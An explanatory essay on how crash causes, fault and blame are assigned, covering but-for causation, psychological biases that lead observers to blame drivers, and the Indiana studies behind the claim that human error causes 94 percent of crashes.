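# Human Error, Road Conditions and Bias in How Crashes Are Blamed

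## What cause, fault and blame mean in a crash

A crash attribution is a judgement about what or who caused a crash. Police officers make one when they write up a collision, and insurers, courts, researchers and reporters make their own afterwards. Most of these judgements name a road user, usually a driver who went too fast, looked the wrong way or misjudged a gap. But the layout of the road, the design of the vehicle, the traffic rules and the weather also affect whether a crash happens and how badly people are hurt, and researchers still disagree about how to account for them.

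The disagreement affects how countries try to prevent crashes. More than 20,000 people died on US roads in the first half of 2021, the most for any first half-year since 2006, while deaths in the European Union fell by 36 percent between 2010 and 2020. In *The Deadly Myth That Human Error Causes Most Car Crashes*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Zipper (2021) credited the European decline to vehicle rules that protect pedestrians and to governments that change a road after a crash on it. These trends alone cannot prove that explanation. Zipper wrote that Americans instead focus on individual road users, through publicity campaigns and police enforcement. Makers of self-driving cars also emphasize human error, arguing that software will remove the mistakes behind most crashes.

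### A crash at the edge of a town

To show what the usual verdict leaves out, Zipper made up a crash. On a foggy day, a man is driving an SUV at the posted limit of 40 mph. As the road approaches a town, the limit drops to 25, but the lanes stay as wide as before, so nothing about the road prompts him to brake. The only sign announcing the lower limit is partly hidden. He misses the change and keeps going at 40. In the town, the SUV hits a pedestrian who is crossing at an intersection without a traffic light.

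Zipper wrote this story to counter the popular claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, and expected that the police would almost certainly hold the driver responsible. That verdict would leave out the fog, the weight of the SUV and the road that failed to slow the driver. Zipper chose the details to make this point, so the story is not evidence of how crashes usually happen. But it is useful because two people can agree on every fact in it and still disagree about what caused the crash, if they mean different things by "cause".

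### Causes and contributing factors

Anglo-American courts mostly rely on the but-for test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Under this test, a factor is a cause if the crash would not have happened without it.

Several things were causes of the crash in the town, or probably were, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. At 25 mph the SUV would have covered about 37 feet per second instead of 59, giving the driver more time to see the pedestrian and stop. A visible sign would probably have slowed him, since he had kept to the limit until then. Narrower lanes might have slowed him even without a sign. A traffic light could have held back either the driver or the pedestrian. On a clear day the driver might have braked in time. If the pedestrian had stayed on the kerb, there would have been no collision.

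Only the last of these is certain. The others are guesses about what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different, and courts accept such guesses if they are more likely right than wrong. Robertson (2009), writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, adds that anyone applying the test has to name the outcome as well as the possible cause. For example, a small car at the same speed on the same path would also have hit the pedestrian, so the SUV's weight is not a but-for cause of the collision. If the pedestrian died, though, the weight may be a but-for cause of the death.

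Whatever happened to the pedestrian, the weight is a contributing factor, meaning something that made a crash more likely or more severe, whether or not it passes the but-for test. Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigations, similarly defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder.

Something can also be a but-for cause without being a contributing factor. Had the driver left home a minute earlier, he would have cleared the intersection before the pedestrian got there, but nobody thinks that leaving a minute later makes driving more dangerous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* gives a more extreme example: a president would not have died from an assassin's shot if his grandmother had never given birth to his mother, but we don't call that birth the cause of his death.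 Lawyers exclude such factors by also requiring "proximate cause", which has no crisp definition and covers several ideas, for instance that the cause must not be too remote and that the harm must have been foreseeable. Courts also generally don't hold people liable for acts that did not raise the probability of the harm.

The but-for test can also exclude real causes. Suppose that a parked van had completely blocked the sign and that the driver was also reading a text message as he passed it. Removing either one alone would not have let him see the sign, so neither passes the test, though together they clearly explain why he missed it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, two acts both count as causes if each would have been a cause without the other. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* reproduces this rule.

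### Why shares of cause can exceed 100 percent

Epidemiologists met the same difficulty with disease. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a cause much as the but-for test does, as something without which the event would not have occurred when it did, other conditions being equal. They define a "sufficient cause" as a set of conditions that together make the event inevitable, all of which are needed for that mechanism to work.

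They illustrate this with a light switch. People think of the switch as the only cause of the light coming on, although the light also needs a working bulb, sound wiring and power. They single out the switch because it acts last and because the wiring seldom needs attention once it is in place. A driver who crashes on the approach to a town is in much the same position as the switch, because he failed to brake a second before the impact, while the lane width was settled years earlier.

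Rothman and Greenland show that the shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100 percent, and say that their sum "has no upper limit". In their hypothetical example, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 percent. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67 percent. The two shares add up to 142 percent because some cases needed both smoking and alcohol and count under each.

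The same calculation applies at the edge of the town. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 speeding drivers hit pedestrians there in a decade, and that a clear sign would have cut the number to 4 and narrower lanes to 3. The hidden sign then accounts for 67 percent of the crashes and the wide lanes for 75 percent. If all 12 drivers would have stopped in time at 25 mph, speeding accounts for 100 percent, and all three figures are correct at once.

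The percentages of crashes attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100, because one crash can have several causes. In the 1970s some scientists rejected an estimate that exposures at work cause up to 40 percent of cancers, on the ground that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cases. Rothman and Greenland call this argument fallacious because it assumes that every case has a single cause. Anyone who takes 94 percent human error to mean that roads, vehicles and weather can matter in only 6 percent of crashes makes the same mistake.

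Removing one cause may prevent far more crashes than removing another, and the size of the effect depends on what else is present. A hidden sign does less harm where narrow lanes already slow everyone down. A long list of causes also doesn't make any single one doubtful. In *Holmgren v. State Farm*, a US appeal decided in 1992, a drunk driver had run a stop sign and hit another car. Her insurer refused to admit that running the sign caused the collision, arguing that alcohol, inattention or speed might have been responsible and that nobody really knew. The judges credited the company with "philosophical sophistication" but criticized it for not respecting the rules of procedure.

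### Fault and blame

Fault is a finding that someone broke a legal or accepted standard of conduct. If a driver was doing 40 in a 25 zone, a police officer can find him at fault without considering the width of the lanes, although he might contest a ticket by saying he could not see the sign. Fog can cause a crash without being at fault, and a driver with an expired licence is at fault even if the lapse had nothing to do with the crash.

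More than one party can be at fault, including the authority that runs the road. A real case from Brooklyn resembles Zipper's story. In December 2004 a driver doing at least 54 mph in a 30 mph zone hit 12-year-old Anthony Turturro as he cycled across Gerritsen Avenue in the middle of a block. The avenue was straight and had four lanes, and residents had complained to the city for two years about speeding there. City engineers studied individual intersections, mainly to decide on traffic signals, and passed the speeding problem to the police. They never studied whether changes to the road, such as narrower lanes, would slow traffic along its length. The driver pleaded guilty to assault, but the jury in the civil case put only 50 percent of the liability on him, with 40 percent on the city and 10 percent on the boy.

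New York's highest court let that verdict stand. The city argued that the driver's criminal speeding was the sole proximate cause. In *Turturro v City of New York*, Fahey (2016) wrote for the majority that an injury can have more than one proximate cause, and that a later crime does not free an earlier wrongdoer from liability if the crime was foreseeable. Experts for both sides had agreed that people drive faster on wide, straight roads whatever the posted limit. The majority decided only that a rational jury could have reached this verdict, which is much weaker than finding that the road caused the crash. Judge Pigott dissented, arguing that a city's duty as owner of its roads is to make them safe for people who obey the law, and that government, not juries, should decide how to deter speeding. The judges disagreed mainly about what a city owes its road users, which crash reconstruction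 could not have settled.

The jury's shares of liability add up to 100 percent because a court has one sum of damages to divide. Causes need not add up that way. If the driver had kept to 30, the boy might well have escaped injury altogether, in which case speeding accounts for the whole injury, and a redesigned road might have prevented it too.

Blame is a moral judgement that a person deserves criticism for what happened. Two people who agree that Zipper's driver was at fault may still disagree about how much he is to blame. One may think he was careless to keep driving at 40 in fog with a town ahead, while the other thinks almost anyone would have missed that sign. Somebody else may blame the pedestrian, who broke no rule as far as we know from the story.

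In practice, people confuse these ideas. Annex 13 states that naming a cause or contributing factor does not assign fault, but the international federation of airline pilots (IFALPA) doubts that readers take notice of this. Its *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that journalists often read only the "causes" section of a long report, and that describing an error as a cause always implies blame. The federation wants investigators to write "contributing factors" instead, as Australian investigators already do. Pilots have an interest in this change because the errors named in reports are often theirs, but the confusion is real and at least as likely with road crashes.

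### How to tell whether a judgement is biased

A second thermometer can reveal that a biased one reads two degrees too high. Crash judgements can't be checked this way, because a crash with six causes has no single right answer. If the driver is one of the six, naming the driver identifies a true cause, and choosing one cause from several is not in itself a bias. There are still three ways to detect a biased judgement.

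The irrelevance test is to change a detail that has no bearing on causation and see whether the judgement changes. Suppose that Zipper's driver was on his way either to visit his sick mother or to collect a gambling debt. If his speed, his attention and the road are identical in both versions, he caused the crash to the same extent in both. An observer who thinks him more of a cause in the gambling version has let dislike of him affect that judgement. The test also applies to the wording of a report, provided that both wordings carry the same information. It has to target judgements of cause, because a bad motive can be a good reason for blaming someone more. Intention can also properly affect what counts as a legal cause, since an old legal maxim holds that no harm is too remote if somebody intended it.

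The omission test checks whether an account leaves out a factor that measurably changes how often crashes happen. If towns that narrow the lanes at their entrances then have fewer pedestrian crashes, an account of such crashes that omits lane width is incomplete in a way that favours blaming drivers. Hauer (2019), in *Crash Causation Studies*, criticises the large American studies of crash causes because their definitions did not count such factors. Only data from many crashes can show the effect, and it does not prove that the factor mattered in a particular crash. New York City made that point in the Turturro case, where both sides' experts accepted that traffic calming other than speed bumps could not physically have stopped the driver from speeding. An omission may also be innocent. An officer who records who broke the law has done the job, and the bias enters when somebody reads that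 record as a full list of causes.

The double-standard test checks whether people judge themselves by the rules they apply to others. A driver who hits someone at the town entrance may blame the hidden sign, then read about a stranger's identical crash and conclude that the stranger wasn't paying attention. Both judgements name a real cause, but the same facts cannot support such different verdicts. However, people know more about their own crashes. The driver remembers the fog and the sign, while the newspaper may have mentioned neither. If the driver judges both crashes alike once given the same details about each, the difference came from missing information. If the verdicts still differ, at least one is biased, though the test cannot show which.

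### When software is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the standard terms for cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. At Level 2, the automation steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 4, the automation does all the driving within set conditions, and no human driver is needed.

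If a Level 2 system had kept Zipper's SUV at 40 past the half-hidden sign, its failure to slow down would be another but-for cause, and the driver would still have had a duty to notice. A Level 4 vehicle would have no driver to find at fault, so any finding of fault would have to be against a company, the town or the pedestrian.

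## Why people looking at a crash blame the driver

Hardly anyone who judges a crash saw it happen. Jurors, insurers and newspaper readers rely on someone else's account, which usually centers on a driver. Psychologists can easily recreate this situation by writing a short story about a crash, changing one detail, giving each version to a different group and comparing the answers. Such experiments date back to the 1960s and have found several reasons why people blame drivers. Some are plainly errors, others are easier to defend, and one should make people more lenient.

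### Character and circumstances

Psychologists who studied attribution in the 1960s and 1970s thought of ordinary people as "intuitive scientists" who consider whether an action reveals something about the person or whether most people would have done the same in that situation (Alicke and colleagues, 2015). In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross argued that observers tend to explain other people's behaviour by their character and underrate their situation, which he called the fundamental attribution error. Edward Jones and Victor Harris had demonstrated it ten years earlier by asking students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess what the writers believed. The students thought the writers of pro-Castro essays favoured Castro more than the writers of anti-Castro essays did, even when they knew that the writers had not chosen their side.

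The driver's action is the vivid part of a crash story, while the fog or the half-hidden sign may be mentioned only briefly. Someone who makes the error hears that Zipper's driver hit a pedestrian while going 40 in a 25 zone and concludes that he is a careless person, giving little weight to the fog or the sign.

*Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* (2021), published in *Experimental Psychology*, reports a test of this pattern in which 360 people considered a hypothetical car accident. The driver was either the participant or a stranger, and the circumstances were either favourable or unfavourable. Participants judged how much to blame the situation and how much to blame the driver's disposition, meaning the sort of person the driver is. Those who imagined themselves driving took the circumstances into account when they blamed the situation,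 but for those who read about a stranger, the circumstances made no significant difference.

The other half of the prediction failed. Participants did not blame a stranger's disposition significantly more than their own, and bad circumstances did not significantly reduce the blame they put on disposition. So the study supports the claim that people neglect a stranger's situation, but not that they think worse of a stranger's character. Participants' tendency to overlook the constraints on someone's behaviour, which varies from person to person, did help to explain how much they blamed disposition. This trait mattered again when the researchers presented a similar accident to 212 people as a mock civil trial, where it was also related to whether they judged the driver negligent. If that is right, the error may be much stronger in some jurors than in others.

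The design comes close to the double-standard test because both groups got the same facts. But people who imagine themselves driving also know how carefully they usually drive and can fill in the scene from memories of their own bad journeys, so they have slightly different information from people who read about a stranger.

Psychologists long assumed that people generally explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's by their character. Bertram Malle tested this in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006), a meta-analysis that pooled 173 published studies. He measured the gap in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap. The average gaps ranged from −0.016 to 0.095, and the average fell to zero once he corrected for null results that journals may never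 have published.

This rules out the argument that crash judgements must be biased because all judgements of other people are, but people who judge crashes may still be biased. Malle found the expected gap when people explained negative events and when events were hypothetical, but the gap reversed for positive events. A crash is a negative event, and in most crash experiments it is also hypothetical. Malle also compared how people explain their own acts with how they explain other people's, so his result leaves open whether observers underrate the situation in both cases.

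Accounts from people in real collisions fit the mixed picture from 2021. *Classification of road traffic injury collision characteristics using text mining analysis* sorted injured road users' descriptions of their collisions. People who did not blame another vehicle mostly described the environment or whatever had made them lose control. People who blamed another driver described what that driver had done and how the vehicles hit, but few commented on the driver's character. The researchers could not measure bias from these descriptions, and the two groups had been in different kinds of crash, which could explain the contrast.

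Observers do take some account of circumstances, and not only of the driver's character, when a story makes those circumstances clear. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin and colleagues, 2021) found in an experiment with 198 people that participants blamed drivers less for a mistake in a complex situation than in a simple one. *Perceived freedom, accident severity and empathic value* (Gleason and Harris, 1976) found that 192 people who read detailed accident scenarios held the perpetrator more responsible when he seemed to have had more freedom to act otherwise.

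### A present or a vial of cocaine

A driver's reason for speeding does not change his stopping distance. In *Culpable Causation* (1992), Mark Alicke, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested whether it changes what people see as the cause of a crash. He gave 174 psychology students a story about a man called John, who was driving home at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. John was hurrying to hide an anniversary present from his parents in one version and a vial of cocaine in the other. At an intersection he hit another car, and its driver suffered cuts, a broken collarbone and a fractured arm. Each student had to name a single primary cause of the accident.

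Every story also contained a rival cause. Some students read that John braked but slid on spilled oil, some that a tree branch had covered the stop sign, and some that the other driver had run a stop sign without slowing down. Each of the six versions had 29 readers, and this is how many of them named John's behaviour:

| Rival cause in the story | John was hiding a present | John was hiding cocaine |
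|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| Branch covering the stop sign | 16 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
| Other driver ran a stop sign | 8 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| All versions | 43 of 87 | 69 of 87 |

The cocaine raised the share of students who blamed John from 49 to 79 percent, although his speed, the road and the collision were the same. The students seem to have failed the irrelevance test, but the cocaine could be relevant. A man with a vial at home may have taken some before he set off, or may drive in more of a panic than a man worried about a present. Alicke's story did not mention how alert John was, so part of the difference could reflect a reasonable guess about his driving.

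The effect also looks much smaller when people do not have to pick a single cause. Alicke asked the same students to rate, from 0 to 10, how far John was the cause of the accident. The average was 5.70 when he was hiding the present and 6.50 when he was hiding the cocaine. The ratings differed by less than one point, but the share of students who named John as the cause differed by 30 percentage points.

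The rival cause affected the students' answers more than the motive did. John's average rating as a cause was 3.87 when the other driver ran the stop sign, but more than 7 when the rival cause was the oil or the branch. Across both motives, 75 percent of the students who read about the oil or the branch named John as the primary cause, compared with 43 percent of those who read about another careless driver. People seem readier to shift a cause from one person to another than from a person to a road. But John was speeding in every version, so students who chose him over an oil spill were still choosing a true cause. Alicke did not run a version in which John kept to the limit, which would have shown whether people also name a law-abiding driver ahead of the road.

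Another experiment by Alicke shows how hard it is to separate blame from other reasons for naming a cause. He told 290 students about a man called Robert who missed a concert after four mishaps that delayed him equally, and asked them for three ways things could have gone differently. When a police officer had stopped Robert for doing 60 in a 25 zone, students mentioned the stop 57 times. When the officer had stopped him by mistake, they mentioned it at most 34 times. Alicke varied the order of the mishaps between readers, so their position in the story cannot explain the gap. However, Robert could have chosen not to speed but could do nothing about the officer's mistake, so students looking for something he could have changed would have given the same answers without blaming him.

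Alicke (2000) turned these findings into a general theory of blame called culpable control. According to the theory, an observer assesses how much control a person had over a harmful event by asking whether he meant to act as he did, whether he foresaw or wanted the result, and whether his act caused it. At the same time, the observer reacts to the person, the act and the harm with approval or disgust. A strongly negative reaction makes the observer want to blame somebody. The observer then interprets the evidence to support that blame, by exaggerating how much control the person had or accepting weaker proof of it. The theory implies that observers first disapprove of John's cocaine, and that this leads them to judge that he caused the crash. In most earlier theories, people decide who caused the harm before they decide whom to blame.

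Even in Alicke's own data, blame adds only modestly to ordinary causal reasoning. In his 1992 paper he also described a man, Jack Starn, who poisoned his business partner, and asked 382 students how far the poison and three other factors had caused the partner's death. He scored Starn by subtracting the average rating of the other factors from the rating for Starn's act. Starn scored 4.98 when the partner would not have died without the poison, and −0.95 when he would have died anyway. This difference of almost six points reflects roughly the but-for test. The score differed by only 0.81 depending on whether Starn had poisoned him deliberately or by accident.

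### How badly it ended

If the same mistake kills someone on one day and dents a bumper on another, the driver has been equally careless on both. In 1966 Elaine Walster published an experiment on whether people judge drivers that way. Her participants heard about a young man who parked his car on a hill, where the brake failed and the car rolled away. Those told that the accident was serious held him more responsible than those told that it did little damage. Walster suggested that people find it frightening to think that a serious accident could happen to anybody, and that blaming someone reassures them that they can avoid one.

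Kelly Shaver was unable to reproduce the result in 1970 and proposed a different motive. He argued that observers who can imagine themselves in the same position are lenient towards the person responsible, because they would want the same treatment. Psychologists call both ideas defensive attribution, though they lead to opposite predictions about drivers. Since most adults drive, Shaver's version implies that most people would be lenient towards a driver who has crashed.

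Jerry Burger's 1981 paper, *Motivational Biases in the Attribution of Responsibility for an Accident*, pooled the existing experiments and found a weak overall tendency to assign more responsibility for severe accidents than for mild ones. The tendency reversed among participants who resembled the person in the story and could imagine being in his situation, as Shaver had predicted. Jennifer Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis covered two more decades of research and again found that people hold someone more responsible when the outcome is worse.

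Studies of road crashes give more support to the effect of severity than to Shaver's idea about similarity. In *An Experimental Study of Defensive-Attribution Theory*, Moroi asked 153 undergraduates to judge the perpetrators and victims of four traffic accidents. They held perpetrators, but not victims, more responsible when the accident was more severe, and Moroi found no support for the hypothesis that personal relevance matters. Robbins, Allen and Chapman (2018), in *Comparing car drivers' and motorcyclists' opinions about junction crashes*, found something close to the opposite of what Shaver predicted. Car drivers and motorcyclists judging four specific crashes both tended to blame the person using their own kind of vehicle. Perhaps each group finds it easier to see what someone in its own position should have done.

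In court, the severity of an injury is supposed to affect how much a liable defendant pays, but not whether the defendant is liable. In *The Effects of Injury Severity on Jury Negligence Decisions*, Greene, Johns and Bowman (1999) varied the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's injuries in a simulated car negligence case and had mock jurors deliberate to a verdict. The defendant's conduct had a strong effect on liability, and the severity of the injuries had a smaller one. *Investigators are human too* (2025) found a similar effect in an experiment about hospital incidents, where the average rating of staff responsibility was 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died.

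Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from asking people different questions. Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, used a story about a driver called Cynthia, whose little brother asks her to drive through a big pile of leaves at the roadside. In one ending she runs over some sticks, and in the other she kills two children who were hiding in the pile. Earlier researchers had found that most people chose no punishment for the first ending and a prison sentence for the second. Nobes and Martin repeated the experiment with 343 people, and also varied how careless Cynthia was, from taking no unreasonable risk to knowingly ignoring one.

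They measured each effect by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor accounts for when the other factors are set aside. For punishment, the ending accounted for 56 percent and Cynthia's level of care for 15 percent. For blame, the ending accounted for only 2 percent and her level of care for 31 percent. The ending's small effect on blame was mostly indirect. People who read that the children had died thought Cynthia more negligent, and so blamed her more. A second study with 341 participants had broadly similar results.

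In the first study, some participants read nothing about how careful Cynthia had been. They did not blame her significantly less than participants who read that she had been negligent, though people who read that she had not been negligent blamed her a good deal less. So when an account doesn't mention how careful a driver was, readers seem to assume the driver wasn't careful enough. Driving into a heap of leaves is odd, which may have encouraged that assumption, and a story about someone driving normally down a street might not produce it. But many short crash reports don't mention how careful the driver was either.

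### Knowing how it ended

When the children die, the danger looks obvious, which is probably why readers think Cynthia more negligent. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that it was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005), a page on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises the three 1975 experiments in which Baruch Fischhoff first measured the bias. People who knew how an event had turned out thought that outcome had been relatively inevitable, an effect Fischhoff called "creeping determinism".

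Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, examined how hindsight leads to blame in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In five of them, participants read about a driver who tests a newly repaired car on a usually deserted highway and speeds through an intersection. In one version no other car is in sight, and in the other he hits a car and injures the other driver. Participants rated how likely an accident had been, whether he had good reasons to expect none, whether he should have been aware of a substantial risk, and how much blame and punishment he deserved.

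Participants who knew about the collision thought it had been more likely and judged John more negligent. They also blamed him more, a medium effect (d = 0.52), and assigned him more punishment, a very large effect (d = 1.45). Knowing the outcome made people think John had worse reasons to feel safe, which made him seem more negligent and so raised the blame. When Kneer and Skoczeń controlled for these intermediate judgments, the outcome had no significant direct effect on blame, but about three quarters of its effect on punishment was direct.

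This effect may not be an error, since an observer who doesn't know how busy an intersection is has some reason to think it busier after learning that a car was hit there. Kneer and Skoczeń reply that people do not endorse the effect when they notice it. When participants saw both endings side by side, 90 percent judged John equally negligent in the two and 86 percent blamed him equally. Only 48 percent wanted the same punishment, so people apparently do think that punishment should depend on what happened.

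The side-by-side result does not fully settle the matter, because people who see both endings learn that the same drive can end either way, and so have no reason to rate one as riskier. A better test is to tell people the risk. When an expert witness in the story stated how likely an accident had been, the outcome no longer significantly affected judgements of probability or negligence, but people still blamed John somewhat more when he hit someone (d = 0.40). Because they had been told the risk, this extra blame can't be a reasonable inference about the danger, and it is a mistake by the standard that most people adopted when they compared the endings.

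Warning people about hindsight helps less than having them consider other outcomes or explanations. In the driving story, having people estimate the risk before they learned the outcome left the effect on blame about as large as before (d = 0.68). Showing people both possible endings and then telling them which one had occurred removed any significant effect on their judgments of probability, negligence and blame. In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the literature, Roese and Vohs (2012) similarly recommend having people consider other explanations for what happened. They also describe how hindsight bias leads people to fix on one causal explanation and neglect other reasonable ones. A reader who has decided that the driver should obviously have slowed down has an explanation that feels complete, and so has little reason to ask about the sign.

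Hindsight can also count against people other than drivers. The other story in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments is about a farmer, Ms Russel, who houses her fruit pickers near a river. She spends that year's budget on new kitchens instead of flood protection. When a flood killed three people, participants thought a flood had been more foreseeable and blamed her more (d = 0.70) than when the river stayed low. A road authority that puts off repairing a sign is in much the same position. If a crash story described the authority's decision in as much detail as the driver's, hindsight ought to count against both. In practice it works against drivers because they are the ones people read about.

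Hindsight bias also depends on how a crash is presented. Roese, Fessel, Summerville and colleagues (2006), in *The Propensity Effect*, compared computer animations of traffic accidents with text and diagrams, because lawyers had begun to show animations to juries. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animations. The researchers warned that a clear animation can give jurors "a biased feeling of knowing" how an accident happened (quoted in *The Psychologist*).

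Animations can also produce the reverse. People who watched an animation until shortly before the crash, without knowing the outcome, judged a crash more likely than did people who knew it had occurred. Roese's team named this the propensity effect and thought it came from seeing things already moving towards each other. Calvillo and Gomes (2010), in *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, had some viewers stop eight animations as soon as they were certain of a crash. Others first watched each animation to the end, then stopped it where they thought a new viewer would be certain. The informed viewers stopped closer to the impact. This looks more like the propensity effect than hindsight bias, as Calvillo and Gomes call it, since people who overrate how foreseeable a crash was should expect a new viewer to see it coming sooner.

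### The last thing before the impact

Observers also tend to see the last event as the cause, as with Rothman and Greenland's light switch. In 1990, Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram isolated the effect of order with a story in which two people each toss a coin and both win a large sum of money if the coins match. The first coin comes up heads and the second tails. Neither player controls the result and both tosses matter equally, yet most participants thought that the second player would feel more guilt and that the first would blame the second.

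The usual explanation is that people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone otherwise, and that they tend to change the latest event and hold earlier ones fixed. In the coin experiment, the first player's heads is already a fact when the second player tosses. Similarly, a reader of Zipper's story can easily picture the driver braking in the last two seconds, whereas picturing a different lane width means imagining a different road, built years ago. The order of the tosses should not affect blame, because the tosses are independent, but in a crash whoever acts last often has the best view of the danger and the last chance to avoid it. That is a fair reason to expect more of them, but not to think they contributed more to the crash than those who acted earlier.

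### Whether picking out the driver is a mistake

Every crash has more causes than anyone could list, so observers choose among them according to their purpose. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished three such purposes in 1970, and Alicke took them up in his 1992 paper. Someone who wants to understand an event looks for the factor that made the difference on that occasion (the lantern criterion). Someone who wants to control such events looks for the factor that is easiest to change (the handle criterion). Someone who wants to assign blame picks the most blameworthy contribution (the stain criterion). Alicke argues that people often use the stain criterion even when they believe they are answering a question about causes.

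Other researchers think people have a more defensible reason for preferring to name a wrongdoer as the cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote a standard work on causation in law, argued in 1959 that we call something the cause when it departs from what normally happens. In their example, a man with stomach ulcers gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, since his ulcers are always there, while his doctor blames the ulcers, since most people can eat parsnips. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock and the psychologist Joshua Knobe extended this idea in 2009 to norms of every kind, including moral rules and laws. They think it makes sense to pick out whatever broke a norm, because that is usually what should have been different and what we would want to correct next time.

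People imagining how a crash could have been avoided tend to change whatever was unusual, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in a 1982 experiment. They described a man who died when a truck hit his car at an intersection. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left work at an unusual time. Asked how his family would finish a sentence beginning "if only", participants were more likely to change the route when the route was unusual and the time when the time was unusual. Both were but-for causes, but neither made his drive more dangerous, and nobody would list them as contributing factors. A preference for the abnormal can therefore lead people to causes that are useless for prevention, though when the abnormal thing is speeding, it leads them to a real danger.

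The norm view explains Alicke's result about as well as his own theory does. Hiding cocaine makes the whole errand wrong, so speeding to do it departs further from how people ought to behave than speeding to hide a present. *Causal superseding*, a paper on how one person's wrongdoing affects how far observers see somebody else as a cause, reports that the dispute is still open, with recent work favouring norms over morality as such and Alicke disagreeing. The paper uses its title term for people's tendency to see one person as less of a cause when another has broken a norm, even though the first has done exactly the same thing. This happened in Alicke's story when the other driver ran the stop sign, although John's speed mattered to the collision whether or not the other car should have been there.

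The two camps mostly agree about what people do but disagree about whether it is a distortion, which depends on the question being asked. It is proper to consider John's motive when deciding whom to hold accountable. But the vial makes no difference to how to prevent the next collision at that intersection, so anyone who answers that question differently because of it has made an error, whatever theory explains the change. Considering which norms were broken is more useful for prevention when breaking them creates a risk, as breaking a speed limit usually does.

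But norms can conflict, and then they point to different causes. Suppose that most drivers pass the half-hidden sign in Zipper's story at close to 40. The driver who hits the pedestrian has broken the legal norm but followed the statistical one, by which the abnormal thing is a town entrance where most drivers miss the limit. An observer who knows only the limit will name the driver as the cause, while one who has also seen how fast the other cars go has a good reason to name the road.

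## How crash studies arrived at 94 percent human error

Professional investigators can measure skid marks, test brakes and interview drivers, so they know far more about a crash than someone who reads a short account of it. But they still have to decide what counts as a cause and how many causes to record, and the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes depends heavily on those decisions.

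The 94 percent claim comes mainly from two studies funded by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. In Indiana in the 1970s, researchers could list any number of causes for each crash, and found at least a probable human cause in 92.6 percent of crashes. In a national survey from 2005 to 2007, researchers normally recorded one reason per crash, and in 94 percent of crashes that reason concerned the driver. The Indiana figure can therefore include crashes also attributed to bad roads or faulty cars, while the national figure normally cannot.

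### The Indiana investigations

Treat, Tumbas and colleagues (1977), in *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents*, studied crashes in Monroe County, Indiana, at three levels of detail. Police reports and licensing records described the county's crashes and drivers in general. Technicians listened to police radio and drove to 2,258 crashes as they happened, where they interviewed the drivers, examined the vehicles and measured the physical evidence. A team of specialists then studied 420 of these crashes much more closely. A psychologist or sociologist interviewed the drivers again, an engineer inspected the vehicles in a garage, and a reconstruction specialist estimated speeds and drew the scene to scale.

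The 420 crashes were not a random sample, because the drivers had to agree to a second interview and a vehicle inspection. The technicians named alcohol as at least a probable cause in 6.1 percent of their crashes, but the specialists did so in only 3.1 percent of theirs, perhaps because drunk drivers were less willing to take part. Until February 1974, the technicians also worked only from late morning to 10:30 p.m. Between 70 and 80 percent of the crashes damaged only property, and fewer than 1 percent killed anyone.

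After each close study, the specialists met to decide what had caused the crash. The psychologist, the engineer and the reconstruction specialist presented their evidence, and a technical writer chaired the meeting. Each specialist then separately picked causes from a glossary of human, vehicle and environmental factors, and the group combined the lists. They essentially used the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. If a factor only made the impact faster, they called it "severity-increasing".

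They then rated how sure they were of each factor. "Certain" meant that they had no doubt, which the researchers compared to 95 percent confidence. "Probable" meant highly likely but not definite, or about 80 percent confidence. "Possible" covered roughly 20 to 80 percent. These are the results for the 420 crashes:

| Kind of factor | Certain cause | At least probable | At least possible |
|---|---|---|---|
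| Human | 70.7% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| Environmental | 12.4% | 33.8% | about 45% |
| Vehicle | 4.5% | 12.6% | 25.2% |

The middle column adds up to 139 percent because many crashes had more than one kind of cause. The column also includes factors that made crashes more severe, but these raise the human figure by only one crash.

Human factors appear in about six times as many crashes as environmental ones when only certain causes are counted, but in less than three times as many when causes rated certain or probable are counted. Investigators may find it easier to be certain that a driver ran a stop sign than that a hedge hid another car. If so, counting only certain causes makes roads and vehicles look less important relative to drivers, whether or not they are.

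Treat and colleagues also counted combinations of causes. At the probable level, 57.1 percent of crashes had only human causes, 26.4 percent had human and environmental causes, 6.2 percent had human and vehicle causes, and 2.9 percent had all three. So more than a third of crashes had a human cause together with a problem in the road, the surroundings or a vehicle.

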